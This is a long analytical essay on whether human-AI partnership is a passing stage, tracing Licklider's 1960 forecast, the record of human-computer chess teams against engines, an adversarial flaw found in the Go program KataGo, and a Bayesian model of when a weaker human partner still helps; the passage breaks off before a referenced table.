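# Is human-AI symbiosis a passing stage or a lasting arrangement?

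## Licklider's 1960 forecast and the argument it contains

Human-AI symbiosis is a close partnership in which a person and a computer share the thinking and do what neither could do alone. The idea comes from J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), a short paper that opened the first issue of an engineering journal on human factors, the study of people as parts of technical systems. Licklider (1915–1990) was an experimental psychologist known for his research on hearing. From 1962 to 1964 he directed the Pentagon's Information Processing Techniques Office. According to the biographical entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, the office had more money for computing than all other federal funding agencies combined, and he used it to support early work on interactive computers.

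Licklider's 1960 paper is mostly remembered for the partnership it proposed, but it also forecasts the partnership's end. In one paragraph of the introduction, Licklider grants that machines alone will dominate thinking in the distant future, and he describes the years of joint work as an interim. The paragraph implies an argument that symbiosis can only be a passing stage, though he never writes it out.

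### Between the tool and the automatic machine

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. Only a small wasp pollinates the fig tree, and the wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree needs the wasp to reproduce and the wasp needs the tree for food. Licklider wanted a similar partnership between human brains and computing machines, with each supplying what the other lacks.

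The comparison with the fig and the wasp suggests more permanence than Licklider went on to claim, because neither species is becoming able to do the other's job. But Licklider called it hazardous to generalise about what computers could do, because their capabilities were increasing almost daily.

Licklider placed symbiosis between two other arrangements. He called the first "mechanically extended man", a phrase J. D. North had used in 1954. In such a system the person does all the thinking and supplies the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, while the machine extends first the person's arm and later the eye. In the second, engineers set out to build a fully automatic system, fall short, and use people for the tasks they could not automate. Licklider suggested that North might call the result a "humanly extended machine".

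His example of the second kind was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, the American air-defence network of the 1950s. Licklider had advised the laboratory that grew up around it. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, quotes a 1958 report in which he complained that SAGE was too much a matter of "men aiding the machine". Its designers had meant it to be largely automatic, but they brought in many operators for tasks the computer could not manage. The biographical entry blurs this distinction by describing symbiosis as Licklider's name for semi-automatic systems with people in them, which his paper excludes.

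A system can include people without being a symbiosis. The operators at a SAGE console were there because some engineering was unfinished, and their jobs would last until somebody finished it. A symbiosis could also become a humanly extended machine while the same people kept working in it, if their share of the thinking shrank to whatever the machine could not yet do.

Computers in 1960 solved problems that somebody had already formulated completely. Licklider wanted them to help earlier, while a person was still working out what the problem was, by finding flaws in the reasoning or showing where a line of thought led. He also wanted them to work fast enough to keep up with events. In his example, a commander formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week gets 47 seconds of calculation and a sheet of numbers 20 feet long, so the battle is over before the second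 step of planning begins.

In the partnership, people would set goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, choose criteria and judge results. They would also handle situations that are individually very rare but together too common to neglect. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and evaluate simple courses of action statistically. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but Licklider gave it a clearly secondary role in those tasks.

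Licklider had modest evidence for this division. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting, or telling an assistant how to plot. Once, he had to compare six sets of measurements of how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also found, with some embarrassment, that he often chose problems by how much clerical labour they would take.

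Licklider logged only his own work, and he conceded that the sample was inadequate. The exact percentage matters little, since his argument requires only that a good deal of technical work be clerical. His argument is weaker where it leaves the rest of the work to people, because a record of how one man spent his hours cannot show which of those hours a machine could never take over. He supported that step by arguing that people were flexible and could reprogram themselves as new information came in, while computers were fast and accurate but bound to their programs. This was a fair description of computers in 1960. In *Licklider 1960* (2023), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that computers had mostly continued to do the busy work while people did the thinking, and that only in about the last year had computers begun to take on some of the thinking in a general way.

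### The interim and its end

Licklider writes that symbiosis is probably "not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". He thinks it entirely possible that machines will eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions that people then considered exclusively their own. As evidence he cites programs that played chess or recognised patterns, and one by Herbert Gelernter that proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. To avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", he concedes the distant future of "cerebration", or thinking, to machines alone.

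It is hard to say how firmly he believed this. He granted the point to avoid an argument, which is weaker than predicting it, and he had a practical reason to do so. Kita recounts that symbiosis and artificial intelligence were competing for the Air Force's attention, and that Licklider presented his own programme as the more practical one. He could concede the far future to his rivals without weakening his case for the next two decades. However, the bracketed "other" most naturally counts Licklider among the enthusiasts (Kita reads it as setting them apart from the researchers he had just cited), and he later funded artificial intelligence generously. The safest reading is that he considered machine dominance a real possibility, saw no reason to contest it, and made his own case about the period before it.

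Licklider also estimated how long that period would last. A study group on the Air Force's research needs had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left roughly five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Counting from 1960, the period would end between 1975 and 2465. Whatever its length, he expected those years to be intellectually the most creative in human history.

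The 1980 estimate was less independent of Licklider than it looks. Kita found that in November 1958 Licklider gave an oral report for a committee of an Air Force study, in which he put the development 10 to 20 years away. The date in the 1960 paper falls just after that range.

Karpathy finds the estimate funny in hindsight, remarking that "20 years away" tends to mean that nobody knows. As far as he knew in 2023, humans still made the decisions of military significance. He also credits Licklider with correctly predicting that the period of joint work would last a long time. The missed date is evidence against the optimism of 1960 about theorem provers and general problem solvers, a line of research that Karpathy calls a false start. It is weak evidence about whether the period of joint work will ever end. Licklider's forecast allowed anything from 10 to 500 years, so its only serious claim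 is that joint work comes first and machines work alone afterwards.

The study group's date marked the point at which machines could do *much* significant thinking by themselves, but Licklider's subtraction treats it as the end of the years of using symbiosis. A machine that can do a lot alone might make a better partner than one that can do little. To conclude that the partnership would end then, Licklider needs further premises, which the paper does not supply, about what the person still adds and what happens to people who add nothing.

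### Who sets the goals

Licklider is inconsistent about how long people will set the goals in the partnership. In the paper's summary, he says that people will set them and gives no time limit. In Section 4, where he details the division of labour, he says that people will of course set the goals and supply the motivations, "at least in the early years".

The qualification applies to the sentence about goals and motivations, not to the sentences after it about hypotheses, questions and criteria. On a literal reading, Licklider marks as temporary only the human function that later defenders of a permanent human role tend to regard as the safest. He gives no reason for the qualification. Elsewhere in the paper he observes that instructions to people specify goals, while instructions to computers specify courses, meaning the exact steps to take. He expects computers to become able to devise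 their own procedures for achieving "stated goals". The machine would then choose the means, but somebody would still have to state the goals, and he never describes a machine that chooses its own.

These six words may reflect only a scientist's habitual caution, so they can't support much. They do show that Licklider did not think it was true by definition that people set the goals.

Recent accounts tend to follow the paper's summary. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of six decades of work on human-AI collaboration, repeats the summary's list of human functions and describes Licklider's vision as one of "deep, co-equal partnership". Its account of Licklider's paper mentions neither the time limit on goal-setting nor the concession to machines. "Co-equal" fits the paper badly because Licklider has people making the "leading" contributions in the early years and machines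 dominating in the distant future.

### What it would mean for the partnership to last

Here, a partnership is *transitional* if it ends, or no longer serves a purpose, because the machine partner keeps improving. It is *stable* if it survives both as the machine improves further and in competition with arrangements that don't include people.

How long a partnership runs does not determine which of the two it is. Licklider's interim would be transitional even if it ran for the full 500 years. The phrase "loses its point" covers partnerships that continue after they stop being useful, as when an official keeps signing decisions that he no longer understands and never changes. The condition about competition also matters, because a firm that is content with its mixed teams might still go under if a rival does the same work more cheaply without people.

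The word "ends" raises three questions, and Licklider moves between them in one paragraph without saying so. He begins with complex technological systems in general, goes on to thinking of military significance, and finishes with the history of mankind.

- Does the partnership end in one task, such as reading a particular kind of X-ray?
- Does it end in all tasks, so that no work remains, old or new, in which a person improves the result?
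- Does it end in society as a whole, so that people no longer have a part in deciding how things go?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. People could lose every existing task and find new ones. They could be useless at every task and still own the machines, or vote on what the machines may do. They could also remain useful in many small jobs but have no say in anything that matters.

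Writers on AI strategy have proposed three periods for individual tasks and fields. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI systems, which begin to be of some help towards its end. In the cyborg period, people and AI systems are comparably strong but have different strengths, so a team of both beats either one alone. In the AI period, the machine has overtaken the person, whose contribution is negligible or even harmful, and the team does about as well as the machine by itself. Fields go through these periods at different times. The cyborg period may be very short, or a field may skip it, and some fields may never reach the AI period. On this view, global supply chains have been in their cyborg period for decades. The scheme keeps Licklider's order of events but drops his single date, and it allows for exceptions, which his talk of "machines alone" does not.

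To tell which period a field is in, one has to compare the human-AI team with the right alternative. *Augmentation* means that a person does better with AI than without it. *Complementarity* means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone drew this distinction in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many experiments. They call complementarity "human-AI synergy".

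*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) puts it as a pair of inequalities. Let H be the person's judgement, A the AI's judgement, F the final judgement that comes out of their interaction, and X the correct answer. Synergy then requires

Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X).

Satisfying the second inequality alone is augmentation. The first, the comparison with the machine, becomes harder to satisfy as machines improve. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compares the sizes of the errors instead and defines complementarity for a particular task, data set and way of working together. Under this definition, nobody can strictly say that people and AI complement each other in general. The definition also includes cases where the team arrives at an answer neither partner had proposed, which is close to what Licklider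 hoped for.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later and largely automated meta-analysis, finds that teams on average do better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two partners working alone. Licklider expected the team to outperform both partners. In a 1957 manuscript quoted by Kita, he wrote that scientists and engineers working with the machine would make a more effective system than either the people or the machine alone. In the introduction to the 1960 paper, he hoped for a partnership that would think as no human brain had and process data in a way not approached by the machines "we know today". Those machines were easy to outperform because they could only work on problems that somebody had already formulated. With much stronger machines, whether the partnership still has a point depends on whether the team does better than the machine alone,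 not just better than the unaided person. Someone who copies every answer from a machine better than himself gains more as the machine improves, so augmentation can keep growing long after the partnership has lost its point.

### The replacement argument

With these terms the argument that Licklider hints at can be written out. It has four premises.

1. Machines will do every task in the partnership at least as well as people.
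2. The human part then adds nothing to the result, or lowers it.
3. Those who run the partnership drop a part that adds nothing, or lose out to others who have dropped it.
4. No part is exempt, the setting of goals included.

If all four hold, human-AI symbiosis is transitional, and in every task.

Licklider's text supports some of the premises better than others. He concedes that machines may outdo people in *most* of the functions thought to be human, but the first premise requires all of them. This difference matters a great deal because a partnership can last even if people remain better at only a few functions, as long as those functions are important enough.

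Nothing in Licklider's paper corresponds to the second premise, and it does not follow from the first. A partner who is weaker at everything may still know something the stronger one does not, or make different mistakes. That helps only if someone can tell when to listen to the weaker partner. A person who overrules the machine mostly when it is right makes the team's results worse. Chess has the longest record to check this against, because teams of a player and a program, known as centaurs, kept competing after programs had overtaken the best players.

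Licklider supports the third premise with an observation about his own time. In some areas of technology, he writes, machines that extended people had given way to machines that replaced them, and the operators who remained were doing what had "proved infeasible to automate". This is what one would expect if the premise were true, but it describes a few large military and industrial systems whose builders wanted automation from the start. Elsewhere people may stay because they are cheaper, because a law requires them, or because somebody wants them there. The premise is about costs and institutions, so facts about what machines can do cannot establish it.

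The fourth premise extends the argument from tasks to society, and Licklider's only support for it is the phrase "at least in the early years". Without it, the first three premises could be true of the work while a person remained in charge and decided what the work was for. The usual reply to the argument is that people are the source of values, so something must always be left to them, which would make this premise false. That reply can mean that people know best what they want, that any goal must be judged by what is good for people, or that people have the right to decide. If a machine could predict a person's wishes better than the person can, that would refute the claim about knowledge, but it would not give the machine the right to decide for them.

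## Chess: how long human-computer teams stayed ahead

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a format called Advanced Chess, in which each player had a PC running a chess program, or engine. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, writes that the aim was to reach the highest level of chess ever played by combining the strengths of people and machines.

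The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, and he attributes the difference to the engines, which he says cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. León held more events until 2002. Viswanathan Anand won three in a row before Vladimir Kramnik beat him. These matches are weak evidence on whether a team was stronger than an engine, because both players had one. At most they suggest that a computer narrows the gap between two people.

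### The Freestyle tournaments, 2005 to 2008

Human-computer teams, or centaurs, first played engines in large numbers in 2005. Between then and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight "Freestyle" tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events, on the Playchess server of the German company ChessBase. Anyone could enter and use any help they liked. The teams ranged from grandmasters with laptops to groups of friends, and some engines played without human help.

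Two Hydra entries, which ran on special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors, were the favourites among the machines. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both were eliminated in the main section of the first tournament. When four players were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

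That conclusion held for four days, until two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a highly rated colleague. Cramton's American rating was 1685 and Stephen's was just under 1400, which is ordinary club level, and some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), many people suspected that Kasparov had secretly helped them, but he denied it.

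Kasparov drew a general lesson from the result. He wrote that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer and strong players with machines and a worse process. One knock-out tournament is weak evidence for a general lesson, because a few games decide the outcome. Hydra also recovered quickly. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that an entry from the United Arab Emirates running on Hydra's hardware won the next event.

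Engines playing alone did well in the later events but won few of them. Arno Nickel, a correspondence-chess grandmaster who took part in the third tournament, reports that an engine player from England shared first place in its main stage, while three copies of the engine Rybka, playing without humans, reached the tie-breaks but did not get through. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing alone, came first in a field of 112 (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came sixth in the ten-player final. Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's author, and his wife Iweta, an international master, won as a team (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

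Preparation probably explains some of the difference between the stages. Nickel (2014) recalls in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the centaurs' superiority was clearer in all-play-all events than in open tournaments with pairings made at short notice. Centaurs who know days ahead who they will play can prepare an opening for that opponent.

### What the person did

Cramton and Stephen did much of their work before the game, as they described in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). In their only win in four games against Dobrov, they chose an opening line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the server. They guessed that Dobrov did not usually play such positions and would answer with the most common moves. Each move added 15 seconds to a player's clock, and by move 16 they had more time than at the start, while Dobrov had already begun to think for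 minutes at a time.

During play they picked a few candidate moves, usually three at most, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones using two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and they sometimes overruled both. At move 23 of their win against Dobrov, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. They moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen to carry out his only sensible plan.

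They also claimed to overcome the "horizon effect", an engine's tendency to miss consequences just beyond its search depth. A person who suspects something is there can enter the first few moves by hand and let the engine search from the new position. Nickel cites a 2014 game in which Black could have won with a queen check followed by a rook sacrifice whose benefit comes about ten moves later. On an ordinary PC, the engine Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to show the first faint sign that the check was good, and Stockfish took three minutes. When Nickel entered the check and the obvious replies himself, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

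The centaur playing Black in that game missed the win because he trusted his engines, which rated the position a draw.

The human in a centaur team therefore chose openings, decided where the engines should search and for how long, and chose between engines that disagreed. This work required knowing where the engine was likely to be wrong, which the two amateurs had studied more than most grandmasters had. Little of it required finding better moves than the engine unaided. The amateurs' ratings measured how well they played alone, so "weak human" understates what they contributed to the team.

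### Regan's comparison of the moves

Tournament placings depend on a small number of games, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, measured the quality of the moves instead. His study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, covers all eight PAL/CSS tournaments and many games between engines. He evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, searching every position to a depth of 19. He included only performances of at least 100 moves and left out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

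Regan used three measures:

- *Move-matching* is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
- *Raw error* is the average amount per move that a player gives away, in Stockfish's judgement, compared with the best move.
- *Scaled error* is the same average, adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player already is, since people make larger errors in unbalanced positions and engines do too, slightly less markedly.

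Regan compared 850 Freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone from the same years. Half of the engine performances came from computer championships and half from long test matches run by a group called CEGT. If the two sides had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places. On move-matching, Freestyle took eight of the top ten, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both error measures, it took slightly less than half. He attributes the shortfall to the CEGT engines, which also did better on error than the engines at all the other computer events. The CEGT engines had two hours for the first 40 moves, while Freestyle players started with 60 to 90 minutes and gained some seconds with each move, so the extra time may explain part of the CEGT engines' advantage.

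The two results can both be right. A team that finds the best move more often than an engine, but occasionally makes a worse mistake than an engine would, leads on matching but loses its lead on average error. Perhaps teams find the best move more often because they compare several engines, and the worse mistakes are human slips. Regan's figures cannot confirm this, because they do not separate the human's contribution from the computers'.

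The design has other limits. Choosing moves that a later engine rates highly is not the same as winning, and players' agreement with the engine depends partly on the position, since some positions have only one sensible move. A list of the top 100 also describes the best performances, not the average one. Regan addresses a possible bias in his earlier version of the study, which evaluated moves with Rybka 3. Many Freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have skewed the result in their favour. The new version uses Stockfish, which existed in those years only as an ancestor called Glaurung. Stockfish usually spent under 20 seconds on each move, less than the players had, but Regan argues that it can still rank them, much as a coarse net can compare how many particles two bodies of water contain.

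With these reservations, the study is good evidence that Freestyle entries as a group played at least about as well as the engines of 2005 to 2008. It cannot show that the people were the reason, and it does not cover later human-computer teams.

### Later matches between centaurs and engines

The fullest head-to-head record of centaurs (human-computer teams) against engines comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, a round-robin tournament of 30 invited players on the InfinityChess server. Before each round, entrants could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Nickel, the tournament director, published the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. By then, centaurs had played 96 games against engines and led 53.5–42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses.

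| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56 per cent corresponds to a modest lead of about 40 points on the Elo scale of chess strength. The sample is also small. If centaurs and engines had been equally strong, the 37 decisive games would still have split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

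The centaurs also had White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so they would have scored about 54 per cent if they had played each colour equally often. Nickel infers that their advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes an example of opening preparation. Alcala, who finished second, was due to play an automatic engine that had lost with the French Defence in an earlier round. He expected it to play the same defence again and prepared for it.

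In thirty games against Cryptic, a private engine running on machines with 16 and 20 cores, the centaurs had no lead. That is too few games to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if better hardware can replace the human contribution. Many centaurs also had a computing advantage in other games because they ran two computers and several engines, so some of what looks like human skill may have come from the extra computing power.

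Anson Williams, a centaur from England, won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with his team of helpers. They scored 20.5 points from 29 games and finished a point ahead of Alcala, according to the final table in The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

Having a person in the team also had drawbacks. An engine playing alone keeps calculating during the opponent's turn and replies at once if it has predicted the move correctly, whereas a centaur loses time while the person operates the programs and enters moves. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five games in which a blunder clearly changed the result. Two of the blunders were mouse slips, one was a mistaken input, and another was an engine bug.

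In July 2014 the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tried a harder version of the test, with a partner weaker than the opponent. His *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes a four-game match in which he used the 2008 version of Rybka, rated about 3050, against Stockfish 5, rated 3290. On those ratings Rybka alone should score about 20 per cent, so the fact that he lost the first two games is less informative than how he lost them. In the first game he made the decisive mistake by following Rybka's top suggestion, and later rejected its advice when it was right. In the second he correctly ignored Rybka at move 16 and reached what looked like a safe draw. Then, tired, he lost the game by playing a move that Rybka had briefly ranked first, without letting it calculate further or thinking the move through himself.

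In 2017 an engine called Zor won InfinityChess's Ultimate Challenge, another freestyle tournament. The best centaur came third.

### When the lead ended

The pseudonymous essayist gwern gives the shortest estimate, in comments that avturchin (2018) reposted to the forum LessWrong in *Gwern about centaurs*. He writes that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade, and that it would have been shorter if anyone had still been researching computer chess seriously after Deep Blue, or if the centaur tournaments had kept running. For Go, he estimates a year at best. DeepMind's AlphaGo misjudged a position and lost a game to Lee Sedol in 2016, so a top professional might still have caught such errors. Gwern thinks a human partner would have been a liability by the time AlphaGo's successor, Master, played Ke Jie in 2017.

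A decade from León ends in 2008, the year of the last PAL/CSS tournament. The 2014 results suggest that the teams' lead lasted longer, though not conclusively. By 2013, Tyler Cowen, an economist who had emphasized the importance of Freestyle chess, found it hard to see any major advantage for the teams, but Kasparov still said in 2017 that a human-computer team with the right operator could beat the best computers. The record is consistent with a lead that was real in 2005, small and doubtful by 2014, and no longer visible in 2017. A long match between an engine and the same engine working with a person, on equal hardware, would settle the question, but nobody has run one.

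Critics of gwern's view also argue that a sensible centaur can't do worse than the engine alone, because a person who simply copies the engine's moves does exactly as well as the engine. This is true only if the person knows when to copy and can do it instantly and without error. In a timed game, copying uses up time on the clock, and Molina's list shows that people even copy moves wrongly. Naroditsky's games show how hard it is to know when to copy, and it gets harder as the engine's mistakes become rarer.

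Even granted in full, the argument proves less than its users need. It guarantees the centaur a tie, which falls short of complementarity.

A human-computer team also stops making sense for anyone who only wants to win once spending the same money on processors would improve play more than adding a person does, even if the person still helps. The centaurs' level score against Cryptic is weak evidence that chess was near this stage in 2014.

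### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

Correspondence chess removes most of the practical drawbacks of having a human on the team. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines, and they have days for each move, so they can check their entries and let the engines run for as long as they like. In 2005 Nickel played Hydra in correspondence games that lasted months, presumably using programs of his own. He won two and drew one.

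If people still add something, this is where it should show. But in recent finals of the correspondence world championship nearly every game has ended in a draw, and draws make it almost impossible to tell. Let *d* be the share of games drawn. If the stronger side wins every other game, its score is

*d*/2 + (1 − *d*) = 1 − *d*/2.

About 61 per cent of the 2014 games between centaurs and engines were draws, so the stronger side could have scored at most 69 per cent. If 95 per cent of games are draws, the stronger side can score at most 52.5 per cent, an advantage of about 17 Elo points, however much better it understands the game.

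More realistically, the better side might win three of every five decisive games. If 95 per cent of games were drawn, it would score 50.5 per cent overall. That lead would be two standard errors above chance only after about 2,000 games, with 100 decisive results split 60 to 40, and a round-robin final with 17 players has 136 games.

Every finalist is a centaur, so the finals compare one person's use of engines with another's and never test a centaur against an engine playing alone. The draws are what we would expect if perfect play leads to a draw and both sides play almost perfectly. They are equally consistent with the person adding nothing and with the person finding slightly better moves that the opponent can still survive. This distinction no longer matters to a player who wants to win, but it matters to anyone using chess to learn about other work, because most other work has no comparable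 point beyond which improvement stops changing the result.

In a February 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, Cowen reports a further change. He remembers the human partner seldom adding chess judgement and mostly deciding which program to follow when programs disagreed, which was only part of the work that Cramton and Stephen described. For some years, he says, engines were so strong that switching between them was pointless. Then engines built on quite different principles, such as Stockfish and AlphaZero, made the choice worthwhile again, and a program took it over. Tom Zahavy and his colleagues combined up to ten decision-making systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero and training each for a different strategy. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone and switched approaches when one got stuck.

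Kasparov's point about people no longer holds, but his point about process still does. Players with different strengths still do better together than the best of them does alone, but all of the players can be programs, and so can whatever chooses between them. Shoresh and Loewenstein have used a formal model of centaurs to study the separate question of how a chooser can gain from a weaker partner.

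### The gap in the Go programs

Go provides the best evidence that a program stronger than humans on average is not necessarily stronger in every situation. In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. KataGo was one of the world's best Go programs and by then far stronger than any human professional.

Pelrine had learned the winning method from a program that a research team had trained solely to beat KataGo. Its games exposed a flaw in how KataGo evaluates large groups of stones arranged in a loop. The attacker slowly encircles one of KataGo's groups while making distracting moves elsewhere. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the group, although a human player of moderate strength would see it. Amateurs could beat the attacking program at ordinary Go.

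KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 several members of the research team tested that defence and two others, one that repeatedly trained the program against new attackers and one that used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

This counts against gwern's date for Go. Six years after Ke Jie's match, there were still positions that a person could judge better than a top program, so a human partner was not necessarily a liability in all of them. The first premise of the replacement argument therefore did not hold even within Go. But dangerous looped groups seldom arise unless an opponent aims for them, so in ordinary games a human partner watching for them would almost never have anything to do. The partner's role would be closer to guarding against sabotage than to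 helping with play, and people needed a machine to find the weakness in the first place.

### What carries over to other work

Writers and officials drew broad conclusions from centaur chess while it was going well. Cowen used it in *Average Is Over* (2013) as a model for future employment, and in 2016 the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, spoke of "centaur warfighting". More recently Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used chess as an analogy for AI's effect on work. When a reader of avturchin's post objected that one can't generalise from games with limited options and full information to all human activity, gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have done so when it suited them. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it doesn't make the pessimistic generalisation any safer than the hopeful one.

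Chess differs from most work in ways that make a human partner easier to replace. Both partners see the whole board, so the person has no private knowledge of the position. Engines can practise against themselves in unlimited numbers of games with an undisputed result. The centaurs' most useful knowledge came from outside the board: what Dobrov usually played, which opening an automatic engine would repeat, how Fritz misjudged certain positions. A doctor or an engineer has far more of this sort of knowledge, and an AI system may have no access to it, which suggests that joint work will last longer outside chess. But the period could also be shorter, because chess engines overtook the centaurs with little funding after 1997, while AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

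So the number of years that human-computer teams stayed ahead in chess is a poor guide to other fields, though the sequence of events may be a better one. People went from finding moves to supervising the search, and then to choosing between programs, and programs later came to do each of these tasks too. Chess provides no evidence about setting goals, because the rules define what counts as a win.

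People still play competitive chess against each other. Jacobs points out in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game* that Stockfish now has a rating of about 3653, almost 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's highest. With a gap of 800 points, Carlsen at his best could expect to score about one point in 100 games. Grandmasters prepare with engines at home, but the rules forbid using them during a game. Because everyone has access to the same analysis, some younger players choose slightly inferior moves that their opponents will not have studied.

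In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) calls himself the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose his job to a machine. But he remained world champion until 2000 and played professionally until 2005. In 1997 he lost his position as the best player, human or machine, but his living did not depend on it, because people will pay to watch other people play even when a cheap program plays better. This demand supports human chess but not human-computer symbiosis, because the players people pay to watch cannot use computers during games.

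## When a weaker partner still helps

According to the second premise of the replacement argument, a person who is worse than a machine at every task cannot improve the machine's decisions.

Decision theory gives a reason to doubt the premise. Extra information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how reliable each piece of evidence is and how the pieces are related, because she can ignore anything useless. The same reasoning applies to a machine that takes advice from a weaker person, so an ideal team never does worse than its stronger member.

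The gain can be large. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A single flag from either means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, because healthy people far outnumber the sick. If both flag the same patient, the chance rises to 83.1 per cent. A hospital that treats only probable cases would act on two flags but never on one, so each adviser would be nearly worthless without the other.

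This works because the doctor and the AI use different evidence and make their mistakes independently. If both had read the same X-ray, the second flag would add much less. Real people fall short of the ideal because they seldom know how their own evidence relates to the AI's. Amin and colleagues show that the effect of AI advice on a person's results equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for using it badly, so the advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the value.

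### Precision and overlap

Suppose a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number, such as how many days a patient will spend in hospital. There are many small cues, each equal to the true number plus its own random error. Each partner sees some of the cues and averages them.

The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. In this model it is proportional to the number of cues, so an AI with three times as many cues as the person has three times her precision. Let *h* be the person's precision, *a* the AI's, and *p* the precision of the prior, which is what anyone would know about hospital stays before hearing about this patient. The precisions of independent pieces of evidence add, and the expected squared error of an ideal estimate is 1 divided by their sum. The person alone has an expected squared error of 1/(*p* + *h*), and the AI alone has 1/(*p* + *a*).

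Overlap, or *λ*, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten cues and she knows four of them, *λ* is 0.4. An ideal person who hears the AI's estimate allows for those four. Her precision then rises by

(1 − *λ*)² / (1/*a* − *λ*²/*h*).

The increase is larger when the AI is more precise, and smaller when the overlap is greater.

### Counting the same evidence twice

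Correlation neglect means treating pieces of evidence as independent when they partly share a source. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann demonstrated it in experiments on how people form beliefs. A doctor might expect a long hospital stay because the patient has a high fever, then become more confident when the AI predicts the same. If the AI based its prediction partly on the fever, she has counted the fever twice.

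The person in the model makes only this mistake. She knows how precise she and the AI are and weights the two estimates accordingly, but she wrongly believes that their errors are independent. With *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*, the team's expected squared error is

1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*².

The first term is the error she would have if the estimates really were independent. The second is the cost of overlap, partly because the AI has less to tell her and partly because she counts shared cues twice. Comparing this with the error of the AI alone gives the automation threshold, the level of precision above which the AI does better without her:

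*a* > (*h* − 2*λp* + √((*h* − 2*λp*)² + 8*λh*(*p* + *h*))) / 4*λ*.

The table works this out for a prior and a person that both have a precision of 1.

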